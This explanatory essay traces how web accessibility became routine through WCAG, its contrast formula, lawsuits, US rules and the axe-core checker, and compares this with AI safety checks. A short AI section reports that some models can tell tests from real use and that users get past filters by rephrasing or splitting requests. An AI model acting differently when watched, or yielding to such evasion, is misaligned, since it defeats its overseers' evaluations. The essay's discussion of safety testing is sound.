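# How web accessibility spread through software teams, and what AI safety practice could borrow

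## Web accessibility, AI safety checks and the question that links them

Web accessibility is the practice of building websites and apps so that people with disabilities can use them. It was a concern of specialists in the late 1990s and has since become a normal part of software work, though many teams do it badly or leave it out. A testable standard, automated checks, lawsuits, purchasing rules and new roles inside companies all contributed to this change.

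AI safety checks are tests, reviews and restrictions meant to find or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI system before or during use. They are at an earlier stage than web accessibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that companies still do most AI risk management voluntarily, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. People who want these checks to become routine face the same problem as accessibility advocates. The work falls to people whose main job is something else, and they usually don't meet the people who are harmed when they skip it.

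### A button with no name

*Barriers to Digital Inclusion 2* (2024), by Silverman, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, draws on diaries that twenty blind and low-vision people kept for ten days in November 2023. One participant tried to buy bus tickets online, but the buttons for choosing a one-way or round trip and for adding the ticket to the cart had no labels. The participant pressed one at random, found out what it did, went back a page and tried another. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Barrier Types*, the part of the study that includes this account, reports 35 mentions of unlabelled buttons and links among 227 barriers that participants described in detail. Twenty people are too few to show how common the problem is across the web, but their diaries show how it affects those who encounter it.

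A sighted customer can recognize a shopping cart button by its picture. A blind customer typically uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. It works from the page's code, not its appearance, so if the code gives the button no name, the customer may hear only "button." A lifelong screen reader user, writing in Be My Eyes' *10 Common Digital Accessibility Barriers for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2026), describes whole rows of controls announced this way. The wording varies by screen reader. PowerMapper, a maker of website testing tools, recorded the screen reader NVDA announcing "Button, unlabeled graphic" for an icon whose image had no description, but that wording doesn't tell the customer what the button does either.

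The reason lies in how a browser handles a page. Developers write pages in HTML, a language of tags that mark each piece of content as, for example, a heading, link or button. The browser converts the tags into a tree of objects called the DOM (Document Object Model), which it uses to draw the visible page and to build a leaner structure, the accessibility tree. *Accessibility tree*, an entry in MDN, a reference work for web developers, lists four properties that an object in this tree can have: a role (what kind of thing it is), a name, a state (such as ticked or unticked) and a longer description. The browser exposes these properties to the screen reader through an accessibility API, a set of functions that lets one program query another. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, explains that the API also carries the user's actions back to the browser. When the user wants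 to press a button, the screen reader sends a "click" through the API, and the browser and page act on it.

Early screen readers for graphical displays had no such tree. One of the first, OutSpoken, intercepted the operating system's drawing commands and guessed from them that a shape was a button or that nearby text belonged to an icon. Birchall, in *Web Accessibility In Context*, calls that method complex and error-prone. The accessibility tree replaced the guessing with information that the page's author supplies. This made screen readers more dependable, but only on pages whose authors had supplied that information.

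Keyboard operation depends on the same code. WebAIM, an accessibility training and testing group, explains in its guide *Keyboard Accessibility* that blind people usually navigate by keyboard, as do many people with tremors or without the use of their hands. The Tab key moves from one control to the next, and Enter or the spacebar presses a button. These users can't operate a date picker that responds only to a mouse. In *Keyboard Compatibility*, a short film from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, a man who types with a mouth-stick encounters a date picker like this and takes his business to a site that lets him type the date.

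HTML's own `<button>` tag automatically provides keyboard operation and the correct role. Many developers instead style a `<div>`, a container with no meaning of its own, to look like a button. Boxhall and colleagues point out that a screen reader then can't identify the control as a button, and that the control works only with a mouse until someone adds more code.

Developers can often fix the missing name by changing one line. A button that contains only an icon might read `<button><img src="cart.png"></button>`. Changing the first tag to `<button aria-label="Add to cart">` gives the button a name in the accessibility tree without changing the visible page. W3C's *Button has non-empty accessible name*, a published test rule, gives similar pairs of failing and passing code. A button that fails the rule definitely breaks a requirement, but one that passes still "needs further testing", a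 limit that matters later for AI. One of W3C's own passing examples is labelled "My button", which would not tell a shopper what the button does.

Other repairs take longer. When a dialog opens, keyboard focus has to move into it, then return to where it was when the dialog closes, and a tester can find a fault there only by going through the whole sequence. The Be My Eyes writer also describes choosing a product, entering an address and then finding that the payment window does not work with a screen reader.

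Still, faults that are easy to fix remain common. *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*, by Wissiak, cites WebAIM figures showing that 30.6% of a million popular home pages had empty buttons in 2026. Birchall says that developers do not know about the accessibility tree and their teams do not prioritise it. WebAIM (2026) considers this only a partial explanation, and argues that organisations find the effect on disabled people easy to overlook. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, but Birchall and WebAIM agree that technology is not the main obstacle to an accessible web. If they are right, the interesting part of accessibility's history is what got some teams to act.

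### How a software team works

Most mechanisms that spread accessibility act at a particular point in a software team's routine, so it helps to follow the cart button through that routine.

A designer draws the icon. A developer writes the source code, the text from which the computer produces the page. The developer works on a separate copy so that customers never see half-finished work. A linter, a program that flags known mistakes in source code before the code runs, may be running as the developer types. It can underline a button that has no name, much as a word processor underlines a misspelling.

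When the change is ready, the developer submits it to the team's shared code. This starts the build pipeline, the automated steps, including tests, that a code change must pass before release. One test might put a ticket in the cart and check the total, and another might search the page for buttons without names. If the team requires a test, failing it blocks the change until somebody fixes the problem. In code review, a colleague also reads the change and either approves it or sends it back with questions. The team then releases the new version to customers. Some teams release every few months and others many times a day. After release, the team learns about faults from error logs, support calls and complaints.

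A missing name takes a few seconds to fix at the linter. After release, somebody has to receive the complaint, work out the cause, find the code and send a correction through the whole pipeline again. *A Prototype VS Code Extension to Improve Web Accessible Development* (2025), which describes an add-on for a popular code editor, argues for early checks because manual testing and testing with disabled users tend to come late, when repairs cost more. But a pipeline runs only the checks somebody has put into it. The Be My Eyes writer notes that a fault can pass every stage if nobody on the team completes the purchase with a screen reader, and by then the team regards the product as finished.

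Outside pressure on these teams grew over 28 years. W3C launched the Web Accessibility Initiative on 7 April 1997, with the endorsement of the White House (W3C, 1997). On 5 May 1999 it issued the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) and recommended them as the means of making websites accessible (W3C, 1999). Most accessibility laws now refer to WCAG. The National Federation of the Blind sued the American retailer Target over its website in February 2006 and won a settlement in August 2008, after which similar businesses began to shift towards accessible design, according to WebAIM's *United States Laws*. In January 2019 a federal appeals court held, in a case against Domino's Pizza, that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers websites and apps connected to a physical place of business. The US Department of Justice issued a rule in 2024 requiring state and local governments to meet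 a specified version and level of WCAG. The European Accessibility Act took effect in June 2025, with common requirements for online shops, banking and transport information, among other things (European Commission, *The EU becomes more accessible for all*, 2025).

The order of these events does not prove that any of them changed developers' everyday work. Showing that would require more direct evidence of how developers worked.

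### Safety checks in everyday AI work

Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line, as developers write a web page. Training adjusts a huge number of connection strengths, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. A reviewer can't find a fault in a single line, as they could with the missing label, so teams learn about a model mainly by running it.

Suppose the bus company adds a customer service chatbot built on another firm's model. An engineer later fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here a few hundred past conversations about fares and refunds. The conversations are harmless, but training on them may still make the model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Screening the conversations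 for toxic content would not help, because they contain none. The engineer has to test the fine-tuned model, for instance by giving it dangerous requests that the original refused and counting how many it now answers.

Another day, a product manager rewrites the system prompt, the plain-language instructions the model receives before each conversation. "Answer only questions about tickets" becomes "Help passengers with whatever they ask". The edit takes a minute and may involve no programming. An ordinary linter won't flag it, and the pipeline will let it through unless the team has written tests of the chatbot's replies.

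Later the company turns the chatbot into an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a database, and gives it a tool for issuing refunds. A mistake about the refund policy that would previously have misinformed a passenger can now lead the agent to pay out money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents carry heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. A sensible check might be to require human approval for refunds above a set amount.

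Several kinds of check are common in such jobs. An evaluation is a repeatable test that gives an AI system fixed tasks and scores what it does. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, adapting as they learn what works. Input and output filters block harmful requests or replies while the system is in use. Monitoring means watching the system after release for problems that earlier checks missed.

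None of these is as conclusive as the test for a nameless button, which gives the same yes-or-no result every time. A model can give different answers to the same question, so an evaluation often yields a rate, and somebody must decide what rate is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in real use. Some models can tell a test from real use, which makes the gap worse. Users can also sometimes get past filters and refusals by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into smaller steps. The report recommends layering several safeguards.

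### Who trains the model and who builds on it

The bus company did not train its model. In AI, the developer trains a model and the deployer builds a product or service on it. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but many deployers are ordinary businesses that pay for access to another company's model.

The split determines who can run which check. The developer can test the model before release but can't know about a refund tool that the bus company will add a year later. The bus company knows the tool well but knows little about how the developer trained and tested the model, because developers keep much of that private. Once the bus company fine-tunes the model, the developer's test results apply to a version that passengers no longer use. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the developer cannot recall a release, and users can remove the safeguards more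 easily.

Websites have a similar problem when an outside supplier provides the payment window. The Be My Eyes writer argues that the shop chose to put it there and depends on it to complete the sale. The American rule of 2024 similarly extends the duty of state and local governments to technology they provide through contracts and licences. An AI rule that applied only to developers would not cover the refund tool.

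### What made teams change

Suppose the developer of the ticket site did label the cart button. A linter may have flagged the missing label, or a failed test may have held up the release. A customer may have sued, a city that wanted to buy the software may have asked for proof that blind residents could use it, or a colleague who cared about accessibility may have raised the problem in code review. The label is the same in every case, but each cause depends on different conditions. A linter can catch only faults that a program can recognise. A compulsory test works only if a manager lets it delay a release. A lawsuit requires a law and a person who knows that something has gone wrong, and a colleague needs time and enough standing for others to listen.

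AI teams that copy a mechanism from accessibility may produce only paperwork if they lack whatever made software teams change their work. For each mechanism, we therefore need to identify that cause and check whether it exists for AI. The answer can differ even within one product. The participant who wanted a bus ticket knew within moments that the website had failed. A passenger whom the company's chatbot wrongly tells that no refund is due may never find out, and so may never complain or sue. An automated test of the chatbot's refund answers could catch the error without any passenger noticing it, but only if someone at the company had a reason to write the test.

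## WCAG: accessibility requirements written so that they can be tested

Testing a web page for accessibility requires a definition of what counts as a pass. W3C chartered a working group in October 1997, which took on the job of writing one. The group published its first standard, WCAG 1.0, in 1999 and spent most of the next decade replacing it. WCAG 2.0, published on 11 December 2008, set the structure that accessibility laws, testing tools and contracts still use.

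### Who wrote the standard

Companies that would later have to meet WCAG's requirements helped to write them. W3C is a consortium of member organisations, and its working groups bring members' employees together with invited experts. When W3C (2008) announced version 2.0, it named Adobe, AOL, Google, IBM, Microsoft and SAP among the participants, along with the US standards agency NIST and Vision Australia, which serves blind and low-vision people. The invited experts came from research, government, standards and disability organisations. The group's chairs were Gregg Vanderheiden, director of the Trace Center, a disability technology research centre at the University of Wisconsin, and Loretta Guarino Reid, an accessibility engineer at Google.

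The group works by consensus. Under W3C's *[PROPOSED] Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* (2026), an editor or another participant proposes wording, and members and outside reviewers refine it. The chairs then issue a call for consensus, which gives members five to ten working days to object. If nobody does, the decision stands. If the group can't agree in time, the chairs may hold a vote and record the objections. Anyone can read the minutes and comment on drafts, but the meetings are closed to the public.

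WebAIM's *WCAG 2.0 Finalized* puts the development of WCAG 2.0 at nearly eight years and links to a first draft from January 2001. By spring 2008 the working group had published twelve drafts and dealt with more than 3,000 comments, according to the Trace Center's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.0 Attains W3C Candidate Recommendation Status* (2008). The group then asked developers to try the draft on real websites and prepared to review more than two dozen trials. Reid reported afterwards that most sites that met version 1.0 had not needed significant changes to meet 2.0. Governments considering the new standard could therefore look at working sites that already met it.

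### From checkpoints to success criteria

WCAG 1.0 was a list of checkpoints, many of them tied to the web formats of the late 1990s. Some left a lot to the reader's judgement. The one on colour asked for "sufficient contrast" but gave no figure, so a designer and a customer could disagree about whether the same grey text passed. Even so, Boeing made WCAG 1.0 its main accessibility standard, and LFLegal (2009), a disability rights law site, reports that many negotiated settlements over inaccessible websites relied on it.

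Version 2.0 replaced the checkpoints with success criteria, statements that a page either meets or fails. Some of these decisions need a person, for instance to notice that "My button" is a useless label. The Web Accessibility Initiative, as quoted by LFLegal, described the new version as more precisely testable "with automated testing and human evaluation".

Each criterion has one of three levels: A, AA or AAA. A page that conforms at level AA meets every A and AA criterion. Governments that write WCAG into law usually choose AA, as the US Justice Department did in 2024.

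W3C also separated the requirements from the advice on how to meet them. The success criteria are normative, so they alone decide conformance. The techniques, which show developers how to meet a criterion in a particular technology, are informative, and W3C keeps them in separate documents. For text contrast, one approved technique is to choose colours with enough contrast, and another is to give users a control that switches the page to such colours. W3C also documents common failures, such as setting a text colour without setting a background colour, because the user's default background might hide the text. Developers may use a method that W3C has never described, as long as the page meets the criterion. This separation let W3C add advice for new technologies without reopening the standard.

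The standard has changed slowly since then. In 2015 the group planned separate extensions for mobile devices, low vision and cognitive disabilities, but two years later it decided to combine them into one new version. WCAG 2.1 appeared in June 2018, nearly ten years after 2.0, and WCAG 2.2 followed in October 2023. The proposed 2026 charter rules out any normative change to WCAG 2 during its two-year term, so 2.2 remains the current standard while the group works on a successor.

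### The contrast criterion, worked in full

Success criterion 1.4.3, a level AA requirement, shows how much detail a testable rule needs. Text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 against its background. Large text (at least 18 point, or 14 point if bold) needs only 3:1. Logos, decoration and inactive controls are exempt.

W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains the minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 for regular text. Older industry standards recommended at least 3:1 for readers with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the 7:1 that W3C requires at level AAA. Research did not completely settle the number, however. Lemon's *Updated Luminosity Colour Contrast Analysers* records that a draft of version 2.0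 set the threshold for regular text at 5:1.

To calculate the ratio, a tester first needs each colour's relative luminance, its brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A screen colour consists of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The formula in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* takes three steps:

1. Divide each value by 255 to get c.
2. If c is 0.04045 or less, divide it by 12.92. Otherwise, calculate ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. Call the results R, G and B.
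3. Calculate L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B.

Green has the largest weight because it contributes most to how bright a colour looks. To get the contrast ratio, add 0.05 to each colour's luminance, then divide the lighter colour's total by the darker colour's. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen.

For example, a page might have text in the grey #777777 on a white background. The code is in base 16, where 77 stands for 119, so red, green and blue are all 119. Dividing by 255 gives c = 0.4667, and the second step gives ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845. The three weights add up to 1, so L is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48, just below the level AA minimum of 4.5 for normal-size text. The next darker grey, #767676, just passes.

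| Text on white | Red, green and blue | Luminance | Contrast ratio | Result at 4.5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #777777 | 119 | 0.1845 | 4.48:1 | Fails |
| #767676 | 118 | 0.1812 | 4.54:1 | Passes |

Hardly anyone could see the difference between these greys, and for a time the checking tools disagreed about the lighter one. *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours* compares eight checkers. Three failed #777777, while five passed it because they rounded its contrast ratio from 4.48:1 up to 4.5:1. W3C's guidance now rules out such rounding and gives 4.499:1 as an example of a ratio that fails.

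Developers adjusted their greys to pass the test. In *Color contrast*, a ticket filed with the publishing software WordPress, afercia called the shortfall "very subtle" but proposed replacing #777777 with a slightly darker grey, and the project closed the ticket as fixed. A test guide from the USDA, the US agriculture department, lists #767676 as the lightest grey that generally passes on white. Under WCAG 1.0, which required "sufficient" contrast, the same people could have kept arguing about whether a grey qualified.

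### What the tests miss

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. W3C acknowledges that browsers may draw very thin letters much fainter than the colour specified in the code, so text can pass the contrast test but have much lower contrast on the screen. W3C advises designers to choose a thicker font or exceed the minimum contrast, but does not require either.

Other critics object to the formula itself. The practitioner pawn002, who built a colour-checking tool used in US federal agencies, argues in *Safe on Paper* that WCAG passes colour pairs that people with low vision can't read. The formula takes little account of the size and weight of letters, apart from the lower threshold for large text, and ignores changes in display technology. The post offers accessibility standards as a warning to people drafting AI safety standards.

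The best-known alternative to WCAG's contrast formula is APCA, the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm. It bases the required contrast on the text's size and weight, and it treats dark text on a light background differently from light text on a dark one. Quorum's *Luminance and Color Contrast*, a lesson for programmers, teaches both methods.

The WCAG and APCA formulas give opposite rankings for the grey from the worked example, #777777, on black and on white. Its WCAG ratio on black is 0.2345 / 0.05, or about 4.69:1, so it passes there, although it fails on white. APCA's public formula gives it a score of about 71 on white and only about 31 on black, on a scale that runs to a little over 100. Proving that APCA is right would take reading tests with people who have low vision, but the two formulas can't both be good guides to legibility for this grey.

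pawn002 considers APCA the better science, but offers experience rather than measurements in support. W3C has not adopted it. A W3C subgroup evaluated it for the next version of the standard and then became inactive, according to pawn002, and the current draft leaves the choice of algorithm open.

The needs of people with cognitive disabilities are harder to turn into tests. Two people with the right software will agree on a contrast ratio, but they may not agree on whether a paragraph is clear enough for a reader with a learning disability. W3C acknowledges that WCAG 2.2 offers only "some accommodation" for learning disabilities and cognitive limitations. pawn002 mentions a formal objection to these gaps, with signatures from more than 40 organisations.

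W3C is trying to close the gap in drafts of the next version. One proposal would require writers to use common words and define uncommon ones. W3C's guidance on cognitive disabilities recommends the 1,500 most frequent words, but the group does not know whether that number works across languages. It has also made the requirement optional, because a list of common words would exclude accounting terms that readers of an accounting site already know. Another proposal would require a summary for texts of 300 words or more, but the group is asking for research on that threshold.

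pawn002 blames such gaps partly on who takes part, and writes that people with low vision had no structured role in revising WCAG. That is too sweeping, given that Vision Australia and experts from disability organisations sat in the group that wrote version 2.0. Still, the proposed charter expects chairs, editors and invited experts to contribute half a working day each week. That is easier for a Google employee than for someone who has to do it unpaid.

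### WCAG 3 and the pace of revision

WCAG 3 is W3C's attempt to address many of these complaints at once. The group published a first draft in January 2021 and agreed in April 2022 to continue with it instead of making more versions of WCAG 2. It confirmed the redesign in January 2024, this time "with objections", according to the decision log in W3C's *WCAG 3 Timeline*.

The draft that W3C (2026) published on 10 September changes what it means to conform. Under WCAG 2, a single unlabelled button makes a page fail, so an organisation that has fixed nearly every fault can claim no more than one that has fixed none. The new draft still requires a conforming product to meet every core requirement, but it adds tiers for reporting progress towards conformance. The first tier covers faults that include those that could injure someone or expose them to unreasonable financial, medical or legal risk.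 The second adds faults that can stop a disabled person from proceeding, and the third adds faults that only hinder them. The draft also has bronze, silver and gold tiers for products that go beyond conformance.

For those higher tiers, the draft also introduces assertions, which are public statements about how an organisation works. A company might state that it reviews its text for clear language before publication. Assertions let W3C encourage practices that no test of a finished page could detect. But an assertion is weaker evidence of accessibility than a passed test, because a company can do the review and still publish text that its readers can't follow.

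In May 2026 the group also decided against a conformance level made up only of requirements that software can test. It plans to explore automated testing as a starting point in separate guidance. Such a level would have been easy to verify, but companies might have done no more than it required.

WCAG 3 is still some way from completion. The proposed charter expects completion in the last quarter of 2027, and its minimum result is a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which developers try out a stable draft. The September draft still needs "several years of work". HTML5 Accessibility's *Last Week in WAI #3* (2026) quotes a member who told the January meeting that even four years seemed too few to reach Candidate Recommendation: "I'd sign up for that but I don't buy it." W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* advises organisations to meet WCAG 2.2 now, and says that WCAG 2 will remain in force for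 several years after WCAG 3 is complete.

### When a law adopts one version

Regulation adds a further delay. The US Justice Department first sought comments on a web accessibility rule for state and local governments in 2010, dropped the project in 2017 and revived it in 2023. Its final rule of April 2024 required the June 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 at level AA, although WCAG 2.2 had come out six months before the rule. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year.

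Four days before the first compliance deadline, the Department of Justice moved both deadlines back by about a year, to 26 April 2027 and 26 April 2028. Its interim rule, *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), took effect immediately and gives cost as one of several reasons for the delay. Associations of colleges and schools had written about the money and staff they would need, and the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy argued that the Department had underestimated the burden on small governments.

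The second reason is that the Department had expected better tools to make the work easier, but concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate" repairs at scale, so people have to do more by hand. A congressman had made the same point about science and mathematics material. The Department added that governments were using generative AI to produce a substantial amount of new content, some of which might also be inaccessible.

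The third reason concerns the design of WCAG. The 2018 text can't change, but it links to explanatory pages that W3C can change. Some of those pages date from 2025, and some links lead to advice on WCAG 2.2, which the rule does not require. The 2018 text also carries a banner marking it as outdated. The Department argues that these materials "alter the requirements" without the public notice that American law requires.

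That overstates the problem, because W3C labels the explanatory pages informative and they can't add a requirement. But the Department has a point about confusion, since a town's web manager can't be expected to know the difference between normative and informative text. When checking tools disagreed about #777777, people looked to W3C's explanation for the answer. Even so, this is a poor reason to delay, because the links will still be there in 2027.

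Disability organisations had argued against any postponement. Signatories to a July 2025 letter led by the Association on Higher Education and Disability wrote that developers can make even complex learning technology accessible, especially if they plan for it from the start. They also wrote that a delay would penalise colleges that had already done the work and deny disabled students an equal part in public higher education. The National Federation of the Blind wrote that the rule was already a compromise, reached after 14 years of consultation, and that the Department had estimated its costs accurately. It also pointed out that governments never have to make a change that would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter a service.

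The Department replied that those exceptions don't spare a government the cost of assessing and documenting its case, or of defending it in court. It also denied that the delay penalises anyone who has already complied. But it conceded that some disabled people will have to request accessible copies of documents and wait for them.

The Department reasonably argues that many small governments were not ready, but its argument that another year will make them ready is less convincing. They had already had two years, and the Department expects the missing staff and tools to arrive without explaining why they would. The delay also does not suspend the Americans with Disabilities Act itself. Palamountain (2026), writing for the law firm Seyfarth, warns governments that people can still sue over inaccessible websites in the meantime.

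### The case for a stable text

Defenders of WCAG can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a fixed, imperfect text did more good than a better one that kept changing would have. Toolmakers, buyers and judges who work separately can mean the same thing by "accessible" only if they use the same version.

The organisations that endorsed version 2.0 in 2008 expected to use it in this way. IBM had begun adding the success criteria to its checklists and development processes. Deque, which makes accessibility software, was finishing a version of its testing product based on them. A Japanese standards group was rewriting its national standard to match, and the US Access Board, which writes accessibility standards for federal technology, hoped to do something similar. Launch-day endorsements are evidence only of intent, but much of what these organisations intended happened. Deque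 went on to build axe-core, a free checker with rules based on WCAG, and American and European purchasing standards incorporated the criteria. W3C made this easier by letting anyone implement its standards without paying royalties and by authorising translations.

A stable threshold also leaves teams free to do better, for example by choosing colours that pass both the WCAG ratio and APCA. The conflict pawn002 describes, between following the better science and obeying the regulations, arises only where APCA accepts a pair of colours that WCAG rejects. In those cases, a team bound by the American rule has to follow the older formula until W3C adopts a new one and the Justice Department changes its rule to match.

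## axe-core: accessibility checks inside developers' tools

A program can test some of WCAG's success criteria without human help. Deque's free checker, axe-core, does this inside the tests that software teams already run. It is a single JavaScript file that developers load into a page. It usually finishes within seconds on an ordinary page, so teams can check every change, which no human auditor could do.

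### How axe-core tests a page

axe-core works on a rendered page, one that a browser has already built, with its styles applied and its scripts running. An automated test opens the page and calls the function `axe.run`. The engine then applies its rules, each of which covers one matter, such as colour contrast or the names of buttons.

Deque's *Axe Developer Guide* describes how a rule works. A selector picks the elements the rule applies to, such as every button, and a filter can remove exceptions. The engine then runs small tests, called checks, on each remaining element. A rule sorts its checks into three groups, named "any", "all" and "none". An element passes if at least one "any" check succeeds, every "all" check succeeds and no "none" check succeeds.

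axe-core returns its results in four lists, according to Deque's *Axe API documentation*. "Violations" holds the elements that failed a rule, and "passes" holds those that met it. "Inapplicable" holds rules that had nothing to test, such as video rules on a page without video. "Incomplete" holds elements that a person has to check because the engine could not determine whether they passed. Text over a photograph is often listed there, since its contrast depends on which part of the picture is behind each letter.

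axe-core skips content that the page is currently hiding, such as a closed menu or dialog. To check a payment dialog, the test has to open it and run the engine again. A team that scans each page only as it first loads will miss every fault in the dialog.

### A nameless button, from code to blocked release

The cart button from the bus company's site, `<button><img src="cart.png"></button>`, fails a rule called `button-name`. Deque's code for the rule selects every button and puts its checks in the "any" group, so a button needs only one source for its name, which can be text inside the button, an `aria-label`, a reference to text elsewhere on the page, or a `title`. Deque University's *Buttons must have discernible text*, a help page for developers, also lists code that fails, such as `<button value="Button Name"></button>`, which looks as if it has a name but gives a screen reader nothing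 to read. The page rates the fault as critical and links it to success criterion 4.1.2, a level A requirement.

A ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker contains the output a developer gets when this rule fails. The output begins with the requirement, "Buttons must have discernible text", and then gives the result of each check, for instance "aria-label attribute does not exist or is empty". It also links to the help page and includes the element's HTML and position on the page, so the developer doesn't have to search for the element.

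None of this blocks a release yet. The instructions for Deque's *axe-core* include a few lines of code that raise an error if the list of violations isn't empty. If the test is compulsory, this error blocks the change. The developer adds `aria-label="Add to cart"`, resubmits the code, and it passes. Nobody has to know how a screen reader works or wait for a blind customer to complain. But those lines don't check the "incomplete" list, so the text over the photograph goes out to customers unless somebody chooses to read that list.

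### Linters that read the source

A linter can catch some of these faults earlier. The add-on eslint-plugin-jsx-a11y extends ESLint, a common JavaScript linter, to check JSX, the HTML-like notation developers use with the React framework. It can flag an image without a text alternative, for example.

However, the linter never builds the page. For example, the line `<IconButton icon="cart" />` doesn't show what HTML the component will produce. A team can configure the linter to treat `IconButton` as a button, but the text and background colours may still be in separate files, and only the browser combines them.

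*Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (Kanchi, Natsuhara and Wang, 2026) describes how a team at the University of Washington checked the websites of its programming courses, which enrol more than 3,500 students a year. The team first ran a fast validator, which reads HTML without displaying it, and then ran axe-core in a browser. With axe-core they found and fixed over 1,000 separate issues on more than 300 pages. The validator most often missed low contrast, links without text, badly marked page regions and misused tables. Neither tool could check whether an image's description was correct.

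### Blocking only new faults

A team that adds axe-core to an old website may find thousands of violations on the first day. If any violation fails the test, the team can't release anything and will probably switch the test off.

Teams usually handle existing violations by saving the first scan's results as a baseline. Each violation is listed with the rule's name and the element's position, so a script can compare later scans with the baseline and fail only on new violations. Developers delete old violations from the baseline as they fix them, so the total can only fall.

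If a redesign moves a button that already lacked a name, the comparison reports the fault as new because the button's position has changed. A team can count violations per rule instead, but then a developer who repairs one button can break another without failing the test. The baseline also removes the pressure to repair old faults, which hinder the customer as much as new ones do.

### Why Deque avoids false positives

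A specialist reading a report can ignore a false positive. In a pipeline, a false positive holds up a release, and a developer who may know nothing about accessibility has to work out that the tool is wrong. Deque's *Why false claims and false positives ruin digital accessibility programs* argues that such alarms make teams lose confidence in automated testing. The company was criticising its competitors, but the argument applies to any test that blocks other people's work. False positives are hard to avoid in AI safety checks, which often measure a rate instead of finding a definite fault.

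Deque therefore promises "zero false positives (bugs notwithstanding)". Deque's *Proposing Axe-core Rules* requires this of every new rule, but says it is difficult because there are always many edge cases. Testers also disagree about what WCAG requires, so every rule has to follow Deque's interpretation. This gives one company a lot of influence over what the standard means in practice. A default scan with version 4.13.0 applies 89 rules, but according to ADA Compliance Pros' *Accessibility Testing*, only 62 correspond to a WCAG criterion. The other 27 are Deque's recommendations, and a team that blocks on every violation enforces those too.

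It is harder to tell how well Deque keeps the promise. Kanchi and colleagues found no false positives among their 1,000 issues. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for its testing tool Accessibility Insights, which uses axe-core. The tool's *Commitment to quality* says most of the false positives users report turn out to be real faults. But Deque's public bug list for April 2024 includes a report that the contrast rule wrongly failed the label of a disabled control. The promise allows for such bugs, and a team that finds one can switch off the rule until Deque fixes the bug.

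The policy leaves some failures undetected. In 2018, WCAG 2.1 added a criterion called Label in Name, which requires the name in a control's code to contain the words on the screen, because people who operate a computer by voice say the words they see. Deque wrote a rule for it but left it switched off. One developer reported on GitHub that Deque's browser extension missed all three deliberate failures of this criterion on a test page. The rule was still experimental in version 4.11, according to Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name*. It became part of every scan only in October 2026, more than eight years after the criterion was introduced.

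Other tools accept some false alarms in order to find more problems. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, built a checker that presses keys at random and checks how the page responds. It can detect, for instance, a dialog that opens while keyboard focus stays on the page behind it. On 31 websites generated from real ones, it reported 309 failures, of which they confirmed 274, so about one report in nine was wrong. It still found more confirmed failures than any of the checkers they compared it with, including ones that inspect a page in a single state. An auditor could accept that error rate, but a team that let the checker block releases would soon be disputing its reports.

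### From one company's library to Chrome

Deque released axe-core as open source in 2015. In *Deque's Accessibility Library*, Barrell (2018), Deque's chief technology officer, recalls the hope that developers and experts would agree on one set of automated rules and stop arguing about how to interpret WCAG. Barrell writes that Google decided in early 2017 to use the engine in Lighthouse, its tool for testing web pages. The engine then became part of Chrome's developer tools, which had 20 million users. In autumn 2017, Microsoft announced that it would add axe-core to Sonarwhal, its linter for websites.

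These decisions brought the same rules to people who had never looked for an accessibility tool. A developer could run them without asking for a budget, and a tester at another company would get the same result for the same button. The old disagreement between checkers over #777777 can't arise between two tools that run the same version of axe-core.

Downloads of axe-core passed one million at the end of 2017 and one billion in December 2023. They had passed three billion by July 2025, according to *Axe-core at 3 billion* (Kumar, 2025). Kumar, Deque's chief executive, calls every download "an act of commitment" by someone who believes in digital accessibility.

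The number of axe-core downloads is a poor measure of how many teams have taken up accessibility testing. Build pipelines commonly download their tools again for each run, so a team that releases many times a day can add thousands of downloads a year without anyone thinking about accessibility. Other teams download axe-core only because another tool depends on it. Two of the three billion downloads came in less than twenty months, which suggests that the growth came more from automated downloads than from new users. The count also leaves out everyone who uses the copy inside Chrome. Above all, it doesn't show whether a team runs the test, lets it block a release or repairs what it finds. Empty buttons, which axe-core detects, are still common on popular home pages.

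### Components that make the accessible option easy

Component libraries can prevent faults that a checker finds only after somebody has made them. These libraries are collections of ready-made buttons, menus and dialogs that developers reuse instead of writing their own. Once somebody who understands keyboard focus has built a dialog correctly, every team that uses it benefits, even if nobody on the team knows about keyboard focus.

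A library can also make the name compulsory. For example, its icon button can require a `label`, and in a language such as TypeScript, code that omits the label won't compile. A developer in a hurry can still enter "button" as the label, but can't forget to add one.

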